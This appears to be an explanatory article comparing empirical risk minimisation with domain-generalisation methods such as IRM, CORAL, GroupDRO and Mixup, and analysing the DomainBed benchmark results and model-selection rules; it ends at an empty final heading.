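# Why robustness methods often fail to beat empirical risk minimisation

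## What is empirical risk minimisation, and what do its rivals do differently?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a machine-learning model from labelled examples. It pools all the training examples and picks the model with the lowest average loss on them, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The resulting models tend to do well on new data from the same source but can do much worse on data from another source, such as scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. Researchers have published dozens of methods meant to narrow that gap, but most of the gains over ERM disappeared when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned and tested a range of methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

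Each of these methods changes ERM's objective (the quantity that training minimises) based on an assumption about how new data will differ from the training data. These assumptions vary a good deal, and there is reason to expect a method to help only where its own assumption holds.

### Risk and empirical risk

Suppose a model $f$ takes an input $x$, say an image, and outputs a prediction $f(x)$ of the label $y$. Write $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the loss on that example. The risk of the model is its expected loss over the distribution $P$ that the examples come from:

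$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has $P$. What people have is a sample of $n$ examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$. ERM puts the average over the sample in place of the expectation and minimises that:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

With enough independent examples from $P$, the empirical risk of a given model comes close to its true risk, so empirical risk is a reasonable substitute for true risk. This argument applies only to data from $P$.

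Common practice has tended to hide this condition. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike, but it also destroys the record of what varied between writers and what stayed the same.

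"Invariant Risk Minimization" illustrates the danger of ERM with a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model can reach a low training error by recognising the landscape instead of the animal. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The link between pasture and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in the training data but can weaken or reverse elsewhere. ERM cannot distinguish it from the link between cows and their shape, since using either one lowers the average training loss.

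### Domains and kinds of shift

A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera site or one style of drawing. $P^e$ denotes the distribution of domain $e$, and $R^e(f)$ denotes the risk of model $f$ on that domain. ERM ignores the domain labels and pools the data from all domains.

Domain generalisation is the task of learning from several labelled domains to predict well in a new one that supplies no data during training. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, state the goal as finding the model with the smallest worst-case risk,

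$$\min_{f}\ \max_{e \in \mathcal{A}}\ R^e(f)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all domains the model might meet. Since no one can list that set, experimenters usually hold out a domain, train on the rest, and measure the risk on the one they held out.

Domain adaptation is easier than domain generalisation because the learner also gets data from the target domain, typically without labels. Suppose a model is trained on scans from three hospitals for use at a fourth. In domain adaptation, training can also use undiagnosed scans from the fourth hospital, whereas in domain generalisation no scans from that hospital are available beforehand. Several of the methods below were first developed for domain adaptation, which affects what one can expect of them.

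Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups that were all present in training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the training distribution as a mixture of groups and ask how a model would perform on any other mixture of the same groups. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, usually waterbirds onto water and landbirds onto land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would still have an average accuracy of 98.8% on the training set. Researchers studying this problem therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst.

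The two problems are not always easy to tell apart in practice. An earlier experiment on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals was presented as domain generalisation, but Zhang and colleagues would class it as subpopulation shift because the training and test domains overlapped so much.

### Colored MNIST, a worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a small artificial dataset on which ERM is certain to fail. It is contrived, but we can work out by hand what each method should do with it.

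Each MNIST image first gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. Flipping this label with probability 0.25 gives the label the model has to predict. The image is then coloured red if this final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that with probability $p^e$ it gets the opposite colour. The value of $p^e$ is 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.

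The shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training domain, 90% in the second, and 10% in the test domain. The two training domains have 30,000 images each, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), so a model that predicts the label from colour averages 85% accuracy in training.

| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Training average | Test domain |
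|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Access to both colour and shape does not help a model trained only to maximise training accuracy. In the pooled training data, colour is right and shape wrong for about 21% of images (0.85 × 0.25), while shape is right and colour wrong for about 11% (0.15 × 0.75). When the two conflict, colour is nearly twice as likely to be right, so the most accurate rule on the pooled data always follows colour. A model that learns this rule has minimised its empirical risk but is wrong on nine out of ten test images.

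The only hint in the training data that colour may be misleading is that its reliability differs between the two domains, while shape's does not. Pooling the domains removes this hint. Most of ERM's rivals keep the domain labels during training to exploit differences of this kind, though not all of them exploit this particular one.

### Matching features across domains: CORAL, MMD and DANN

A neural network classifier $f = w \circ \phi$ consists of a featuriser $\phi$, which turns the input into $d$ numbers called features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a label. Alignment methods add a penalty to ERM's loss that grows when the features have different distributions in different domains. If scans from two hospitals produce features with similar distributions, a classifier that works on one hospital's features is more likely to work on the other's.

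A theorem stands behind this intuition. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, start from a bound proved by Ben-David and colleagues which, leaving out terms for sample size, has this form:

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \text{divergence} + \text{best joint error}$$

The source is the labelled domain, and the target is the domain where the model will be used. The divergence measures how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart from the features. The best joint error is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can reach on both domains. ERM minimises only the source error, whereas alignment also tries to reduce the divergence, which is why it was expected to do better. The bound guarantees little unless the best joint error is already small. Arjovsky and colleagues add that people often treat this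 error as a constant even though it depends on the features, so changing the features to reduce the divergence can increase it.

The alignment methods differ in how they measure the mismatch. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariances. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, minimise

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the features in the two domains, whose entries record how each pair of features varies together. The squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ sums the squared entries of their difference, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The objective needs the classification loss because the network could otherwise send every image to the same point, which would make the covariances match but the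 features useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use a version that also matches the means of the features.

Two distributions can share means and covariances and still differ. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) makes a fuller comparison with the help of a kernel $k(h, h')$, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(h,h') = \exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. For feature vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ from one domain and $g_1, \ldots, g_m$ from another,

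$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(h_i, h_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(g_j, g_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(h_i, g_j)$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two domains is the sum of the average feature similarities within each domain, minus twice the average similarity across them. These terms cancel when the two sets of features are alike. With a suitable kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, a property that *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) relies on in an engineering application. For training on $K$ domains, *Multi-Domain Adversarial Feature Generalization for Person Re-Identification* (2020) averages the discrepancy over all pairs of domains and adds the result to the loss.

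The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues replaces the formula for the mismatch with a second classifier, trained to predict which domain an example came from. The objective is

$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda\, L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d)$$

where $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the featuriser, the label classifier and the domain classifier, $L_y$ is the loss on the labels and $L_d$ the loss on the domains. Training minimises $E$ over $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ and maximises it over $\theta_d$. Because of the minus sign, maximising over $\theta_d$ produces the best domain classifier available, and minimising over $\theta_f$ produces features on which that classifier does badly. A "gradient reversal layer" between the featuriser and the domain classifier lets ordinary gradient descent do both jobs in one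 pass. It leaves the features alone on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back.

Ganin, Sun and their co-authors designed these penalties for domain adaptation, where unlabelled target data are available, so the penalties reduce the same divergence that appears in the bound. In domain generalisation there are no target data, so one can only align the training domains with each other. This adds the assumption, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) describe in *Learning to Generalize*, that whatever the training domains have in common will persist in the new one.

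Alignment also depends on the mix of labels staying roughly constant across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two domains that differ only in how common the positive label is: half the examples are positive in the first and nine-tenths in the second. If the features have the same distribution in both, the predictions do too. A classifier that labels half of the first domain positive, as it should, must then label half of the second positive, so it can be right on at most 60% of the second domain. A classifier trained on the first domain without alignment would have worked well on both.

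Colored MNIST exposes another gap in methods that match features across domains. The two labels are about equally common, so roughly half the images are red and half green in every domain, including the test domain. The features of a model that uses only colour therefore already match across domains, and CORAL, MMD and DANN barely penalise it. A variant of DANN that matches features separately within each label would penalise it, because the share of images labelled 1 that are red is 80% in one training domain and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that conditional methods of this kind could in principle solve Colored MNIST, but add that they would fail if the mix of digits changed between domains.

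### Penalising unstable relations: IRM and VREx

What varies in Colored MNIST is how reliably each colour indicates the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) targets this directly. It looks for an invariant predictor, one built on features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues write it as a constrained problem:

$$\min_{\phi,\, w}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \phi)\ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

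Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training domains and $\bar{w}$ is any candidate classifier. The sum is the usual training loss. The constraint requires a single classifier $w$ on top of $\phi$ to be optimal in each training domain separately. Colour violates this constraint because a red image has label 1 with probability 0.8 in the first domain and 0.9 in the second, so the best classifier differs between them. Shape satisfies it because shape matches the label with probability 0.75 in both domains.

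Solving this exactly would mean running a fresh optimisation inside every constraint, so the authors propose a practical form, IRMv1:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big( R^e(f) + \lambda \cdot \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot f) \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

Now $f$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The gradient $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ measures how the risk in domain $e$ changes as the output is scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when no slight rescaling would lower that risk. $\lambda$ again sets the weight of the penalty.

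Colored MNIST shows how this works. Suppose the model outputs the log-odds of label 1, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy. For a red image the best log-odds are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first training domain and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the second. Whatever single value a colour-based model settles on, short of zero, scaling it would lower the loss in at least one domain, and the penalty is positive. For a shape-based model the best value is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in both domains and the penalty vanishes. (A model that outputs zero for every image has no penalty either, which is one reason the ordinary risk remains in the objective.)

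The authors' case for beating ERM rests on a regression example too. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$ and let $Y$ cause $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0, v)$ is Gaussian noise with variance $v$, and $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Least squares on both inputs gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 10/11 in the first domain and 20/21 in the second, and gives $X_1$ almost none. If something then disturbs $X_2$ in a new domain, the error has no limit. Regressing on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in every domain. The fit in training is worse, but the rule survives any change to $X_2$. Feature alignment would miss it, since the variance of $X_1$ itself differs between the domains.

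IRM needs a representation whose relation to the label holds in the new domain as well as the old ones, and training domains that differ enough to reveal which relations are unstable. Two random halves of one dataset would reveal nothing, because they follow the same distribution. But splitting the data on an arbitrary variable can break the relation IRM is meant to find.

A simpler penalty comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). Its method VREx, for variance risk extrapolation, minimises

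$$\beta \cdot \text{Var}\big(R^1(f), \ldots, R^m(f)\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f)$$

where $m$ is the number of training domains and $\beta \ge 0$ sets how much weight falls on making the risks equal. At $\beta = 0$ the variance drops out and the method reduces to ERM. For a rough calculation on Colored MNIST, let error rates stand in for the smooth loss that real training uses. The colour rule has errors of 0.2 and 0.1, with a sum of 0.3 and a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule has errors of 0.25 and 0.25, with a sum of 0.5 and no variance. Shape wins once $\beta$ exceeds 80. The method thus accepts a higher training error in both domains as the price of evenness.

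Equal risk across the training domains can help in a test domain where colour reverses because it allows extrapolation beyond the training range. Mixing the two training domains in ordinary proportions only produces data in which colour is between 80% and 90% reliable. But if weights can be negative, as long as they add up to 1, eight parts of the first domain minus seven parts of the second gives 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1, which is the reliability of colour in the test domain. A model with equal risk in both training domains has that same risk under every such combination. This approach assumes that test domains differ from the training domains in the same ways that the training domains differ from each other, though possibly by more.

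VREx can work poorly when noise varies by domain. If one hospital records diagnoses less carefully than another, even an ideal model has a higher risk there, and the variance penalty can push training towards making predictions worse for the more careful hospital. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, IRM handles this case better because it requires only the expected label given the features to stay constant across domains. VREx has the advantage under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right label for a given input does not. Every predictor is then already invariant, so IRM offers no improvement over ERM, while VREx's penalty can still shift training towards the domains where the model performs badly.

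### Weighting the worst case: GroupDRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) keeps ERM's loss and changes how it combines the groups. In place of the average, Sagawa and colleagues minimise the largest group loss:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $g$ runs over the groups and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, so the quantity after the maximum is the group's average loss. The method assumes that the test distribution will be some mixture of these groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so an upper bound on that group's loss holds for every mixture. The method can be expected to do better than ERM on a dataset like Waterbirds, where one group of 56 images has about 1% of the weight in the average loss but can determine the maximum by itself.

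The method needs to know the group of every training example, though not of test examples. Its results depend heavily on who defines the groups and how. If the groups are the two training domains of Colored MNIST, the colour rule has a worst-group error of 20% and the shape rule 25%, so minimising the maximum error selects colour. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the solution to this kind of worst-case problem is a stationary point of some weighted average of the domain risks. No weighting gives the shape rule a lower average error when the colour rule has the lower error in both domains.

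If we instead define one group for each combination of label and colour, the colour rule is wrong on every image in the two groups where colour and label disagree. The shape rule is wrong on 25% of the images in each of the four groups, so the same objective now favours shape by a wide margin. But defining these groups requires knowing beforehand that colour is the problem, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge using prior knowledge of the spurious correlation to define them.

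### Rehearsing the shift: MLDG

Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), from Li and colleagues, stages a small domain shift at every step of training. Each iteration splits the training domains into a "meta-train" part and a "meta-test" part. The algorithm computes a trial update from the meta-train domains, measures the loss of the updated model on the meta-test domains, and then adjusts the original parameters to lower both losses together:

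$$\min_{\Theta}\ F(\Theta) + \beta\, G\big(\Theta - \alpha F'(\Theta)\big)$$

$\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $F$ for the average loss on the meta-train domains, $F'$ for its gradient, $\alpha$ for the size of the trial step, $G$ for the average loss on the meta-test domains, and $\beta$ for the weight of the meta-test loss. Since $G$ is evaluated after the trial step, which depends on $\Theta$, the full gradient involves second derivatives.

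A first-order approximation makes the purpose clearer. It turns the objective into

$$F(\Theta) + \beta\, G(\Theta) - \alpha\beta\, F'(\Theta) \cdot G'(\Theta)$$

The first two terms are ordinary training on all the domains. The last term adds the dot product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way, so the objective favours parameters at which a change that helps one set of domains also helps the other. ERM has no such preference and can lower its average loss by fitting whichever domain is easiest. Li and colleagues expected the preference for agreement to reduce overfitting to single domains.

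MLDG assumes that the differences between training domains resemble the difference between those domains and the real test domain. This assumption fails in Colored MNIST, where colour is 80% and 90% reliable in the two training domains but only 10% reliable in the test domain. An untrained model can lower its loss in both training domains by relying on colour. At least early in training, the gradients from both domains therefore favour using colour, and MLDG has no basis for discouraging it.

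### Mixing examples: Mixup

Mixup leaves the loss function alone and changes the data. It draws two training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ and trains on a blend of them:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the setting $\alpha > 0$ controls how strong the blending tends to be. An image that is 70% one photograph and 30% another gets a label split in the same ratio. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, nearly all the weight goes to one of the two examples, and the method becomes ERM.

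The original paper, *mixup* (2017), notes that the empirical risk measures a model's behaviour only at the training points. Training on blends of two examples also constrains the model between those points and encourages its predictions to change linearly from one to the other, which should make them less erratic on inputs outside the training set. For domain generalisation, *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup* (2020) blends examples from two arbitrary training domains, so that the blends also fall between domains.

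Mixup relies on the assumption, spelled out in *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization* (2022), that a linear blend of inputs should have the matching linear blend of labels. This is a claim about the world, and it changes the fitted model even in tiny problems. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) works through a case with a single input that is either −1 or 1, where a quarter of the examples at −1 and three-quarters of those at 1 are positive. ERM with a logistic model reproduces those two frequencies exactly. Mixup adds examples in between, whose expected labels lie on the straight line joining the two frequencies. Halfway between 0 and 1, ERM's S-shaped curve gives a probability of 0.634, while the line gives 0.625. This small difference is enough to shift the best parameters under Mixup towards a flatter, less confident curve.

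On Colored MNIST, Mixup would blend red images with green ones and mix their labels in the same proportions. Colour would still predict the label about as well as before, so the blending would not push the model to use shape instead. Mixup is more likely to help when a new domain falls between the old ones, as a drawing style midway between sketch and cartoon might.

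## What did DomainBed find when it tested the methods under equal conditions?

Papers on domain generalisation had reported steady progress. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the best published accuracy on unseen domains rose from about 69% in 2017 to about 84% in 2019. But the papers used different networks, data augmentation and ways of choosing settings, so it was hard to tell how much of the progress came from the methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a software testbed, DomainBed, to compare ERM with the other methods under equal conditions.

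Their study has two versions. The July 2020 version compares ERM with eight other methods. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021 adds five more and repeats the experiments from scratch, so its numbers differ a little.

### Seven datasets and one procedure

Both versions use the same seven image-classification datasets.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
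| Colored MNIST | 3 degrees of agreement between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | 4 photograph collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product images, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera traps photographing wild animals | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

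Each domain serves in turn as the held-out test domain. On the five datasets that do not come from MNIST, every method starts training from the same backbone, a 50-layer image network called ResNet-50 that was pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Every method also uses the same image augmentation, with random crops, flips and colour changes. On the two MNIST datasets, every method trains a small network from scratch, without augmentation.

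Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. For every method, including ERM, DomainBed tries 20 random combinations of hyperparameters per test domain, drawn from fixed ranges. IRM's penalty weight, for example, ranges from 0.1 to 100,000. In the published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked on PACS whether 20 combinations were enough. When they chose the model by its accuracy on the training domains, ERM scored 85.5% with 20 combinations and 85.2% with 100.

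DomainBed then repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, so its error bars include the variation from the hyperparameter search. Many earlier papers had repeated only the final training run, so a method may have won because its search happened to find better settings.

The seven datasets have 31 domains in total, so testing nine methods with 20 settings each and three repeats means training 16,740 networks. One of the rules for choosing a model requires many more, which brought the total to 45,900 in the first version. The total rose to 58,000 in the published version.

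### Three rules for choosing a model

Model selection is the choice of hyperparameters and training checkpoint from among the trained models. In ordinary machine learning, researchers routinely hold out some data from the training distribution and pick the model that does best on it. In domain generalisation they have no data from the test distribution, and many papers did not explain how the model was chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore compared three selection rules. Suppose that sketches are the test domain in PACS and the training domains are photographs, art and cartoons. DomainBed sets aside 20% of each domain for selection.

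Training-domain validation pools the set-aside photographs, art and cartoons and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It takes little compute and anyone can use it, and it makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.

Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task by testing models on domains they were not trained on. For each combination of hyperparameters, it trains three extra models, each on two of the three training domains, and measures each model on the domain left out. It then uses the combination with the best average performance to train a final model on all three domains. It assumes that the training and test domains come from the same distribution of domains.

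Oracle selection uses the set-aside sketches and their labels. A real user would not have these, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the rule a valid way to benchmark. They include it because it gives some idea of what a better rule might achieve. They allow only one evaluation on the test domain for each combination of hyperparameters, at the end of training, because with unlimited access one could train on the test domain.

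Researchers who propose a method should also say how to select its hyperparameters, because selection, like the method itself, requires an assumption about the test data. If they report oracle results, they should label them and limit access to the test domain. Comparing a method tuned with oracle selection to a baseline tuned without it is invalid.

Some later researchers defend the oracle. *Moment Alignment* (2025) calls it the more realistic rule, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the target domain. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) supports it by arguing that models with equally good scores in the training domains can behave very differently elsewhere. Both points seem right, but a practitioner with labelled target data can also train on that data, and then the problem is no longer domain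 generalisation.

### The averages

These are the first version's average accuracies over all seven datasets, in per cent. C-DANN is the variant of DANN that matches features separately for each label.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
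| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

With training-domain validation, only CORAL and Mixup beat ERM, CORAL by 0.2 points and Mixup by 0.1. The largest lead over ERM under any model-selection rule is MMD's 0.9 points, with leave-one-domain-out validation. Several methods do worse than ERM by more than 0.9 points.

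The published version has similar results. With training-domain validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 66.6% for ERM and 67.5% for CORAL. SagNet, which randomises the style of images while keeping their content, was next after CORAL with 67.2%. IRM scored 65.4% and GroupDRO 64.8%. No improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level. They advised practitioners to use ERM or CORAL.

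They also state that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. That is true of the first version, but in the published version CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out. The largest part of this gap comes from Terra Incognita, where results varied widely between repeats. At one camera location, ERM scored 34.4% with a standard error of 5.6, and CORAL 52.4% with a standard error of 7.2. I would not read much into CORAL's lead there, but the claim as worded is slightly too strong.

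The one-point limit also depends on which datasets are averaged. ERM and CORAL score almost the same on the two MNIST datasets under training-domain validation, and without those datasets CORAL's lead in the published version grows from 0.9 to 1.3 points (64.6% against ERM's 63.3%). Tuning can change ERM's average by nearly as much. *SWAD* (2021), which proposes a rival training method, used a redesigned hyperparameter search with about a tenth as many runs, and ERM's average rose from 63.3% to 64.2%.

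### What the averages hide

GroupDRO's low average comes mostly from one dataset. In the first version it scored 33.7% on DomainNet, where ERM scored 41.2%. Averaged over the other six datasets, it trailed ERM by less than half a point. The DomainNet gap was about as large with oracle selection (34.0% against 41.6%), so the selection rule does not explain it. DomainBed uses the domains as GroupDRO's groups. One plausible cause, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not test, is that a hard domain keeps the highest loss throughout training, so GroupDRO gives it most of the weight and learns less from the others.

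On Colored MNIST, with training-domain validation, each of the nine methods averages about 52% across the three test domains. ERM scores about 73% on each of the two domains where colour usually agrees with the label, but 10% on the third, where that relationship is reversed.

The 73% arises because colour is nearly useless in the pooled training data. When the held-out domain is the one where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, colour agrees with the label 80% and 10% of the time in the other two, or 45% overall. ERM therefore learns shape, which is right 75% of the time. So only the reversed domain tests for the failure IRM was designed to prevent, and there IRM scored 10.1%, no better than ERM.

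With oracle selection, IRM's accuracy in the reversed domain jumps to 65.2%, while ERM's rises to 30.0%. The two methods stay within half a point of each other in the other two domains, so IRM's lead in average accuracy on the dataset, 70.2% against 58.5%, comes from the reversed domain. The random search had evidently produced IRM models that relied mainly on shape, but training-domain validation did not select them because its validation images came from the two ordinary domains, where following colour gives higher accuracy than following shape.

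Leave-one-domain-out does not help, because colour still predicts the label in whichever of those two domains is withheld. It also lowers accuracy in the other cases. When the 90% domain is the test domain, the rule trains on the 80% domain and checks on the reversed one, then swaps them. A model that learned to rely on colour scores 10% in the first check and 20% in the second, while one that learned nothing scores 50% in both. The rule therefore probably favours settings that learn very little, and ERM's accuracy in the two ordinary domains falls from about 73% to about 46%.

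This one dataset has a surprising influence on the averages:

- ERM loses 3.2 points on average when leave-one-domain-out replaces training-domain validation, and Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of them.
- MMD's 0.9-point lead under leave-one-domain-out comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets MMD trails ERM slightly.
- IRM beats ERM by 0.3 points under oracle selection, but without Colored MNIST it trails by about 1.8.

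Some methods also made small gains on individual datasets that are not visible in the averages. On Office-Home, Mixup and CORAL beat ERM under all three selection rules in both versions of the study, usually by one to two points. With training-domain validation, CORAL scored 68.7% in the published version and ERM scored 66.5%. Since the two versions come from separate runs, this looks like a real effect on that dataset. Other gains did not recur in the second run. MMD beat ERM on Terra Incognita by 2.1 points in the first version but lost to it by 3.9 in the published one.

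### Could a better selection rule change the result?

Oracle selection raised ERM's average by 1.9 points in the first version, and nearly all of the gain came from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took this as a sign that better selection rules might be worth looking for.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared ways of choosing hyperparameters. For each of eight tasks on VLCS and Office-Home, he trained models with 64 combinations of hyperparameters and evaluated them all on the test domain. On average, the combination picked by training-domain validation scored 0.9 points below the best of the 64, and the one picked by leave-one-domain-out validation scored 2.1 points below it. He then designed a compromise that keeps the top 16 combinations by training-domain validation and chooses among them by leave-one-domain-out accuracy,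 with a deduction for uneven results across domains.

Zaveri specified this rule before testing it on Terra Incognita and on SVIRO, a dataset with ten domains. It beat training-domain validation by an average of 0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0), but did worse on nine of the 14 test domains. One possible reason is that leave-one-domain-out scores models trained on one fewer domain than the final model. The experiment used a smaller backbone and only 200 training steps per model, so it doesn't exclude the possibility of a better rule. It does suggest that a rule isn't good just because it resembles the real task.

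There may be more to gain from choosing the checkpoint, since DomainBed's oracle uses only the last one. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on the training domains to the one from the same training run with the best accuracy on the test domain. Choosing by validation accuracy captured about 53% of the gain available from choosing by test accuracy in one setting, and about 26% in the other. The remaining gap probably overstates what a better rule could recover without test data, because the highest test accuracy among many checkpoints is partly luck.

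### Why did ERM do so well?

ERM kept up with the other methods tested in DomainBed. In the first version, it also beat the best published result on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison: 98.0% against 97.2% on Rotated MNIST, 77.4% against 75.9% on VLCS, 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home.

They suspected four reasons:

1. They used a larger network than most earlier work on VLCS and PACS, ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18.
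2. They used strong data augmentation.
3. They tuned the hyperparameters carefully.
4. On Rotated MNIST they used all the digits, where earlier work had built every domain from the same 1,000.

The published version tests the first two. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, and augmentation added 0.5. The 3.7-point figure understates the effect of the larger network because the average includes the two MNIST datasets, which use neither network. On the other five datasets, the larger network added about five points, several times CORAL's lead over ERM. Augmentation helped on PACS and Terra Incognita and slightly hurt on VLCS and Office-Home when the backbone was ResNet-50. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that ImageNet pretraining had already used augmentation, so the pretrained networks already had some of its benefit.

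These reasons explain why ERM overtook the older published numbers, but not why it tied with its rivals inside DomainBed, where they had the same network, augmentation and tuning. The authors' explanation for the tie is that most of the methods have settings under which they behave like ERM. If the weight of a penalty is close to zero, the loss is nearly the same as ERM's. A method whose penalty does not help can therefore still match ERM, provided that the search finds such a setting and the selection rule picks it.

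Results for Representation Self-Challenging (RSC) show how much the test conditions matter. RSC repeatedly discards the features that the network relies on most, to force it to use others. Its inventors had reported 87.8% on PACS, better than ERM's 85.5% in the published version of DomainBed. (For this reason, the published version claims only that ERM beats earlier results on average, by 81.9% to 81.6% over four datasets.) But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC in DomainBed with training-domain validation, it scored 85.2% on PACS, slightly below ERM.

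### What the authors did not claim

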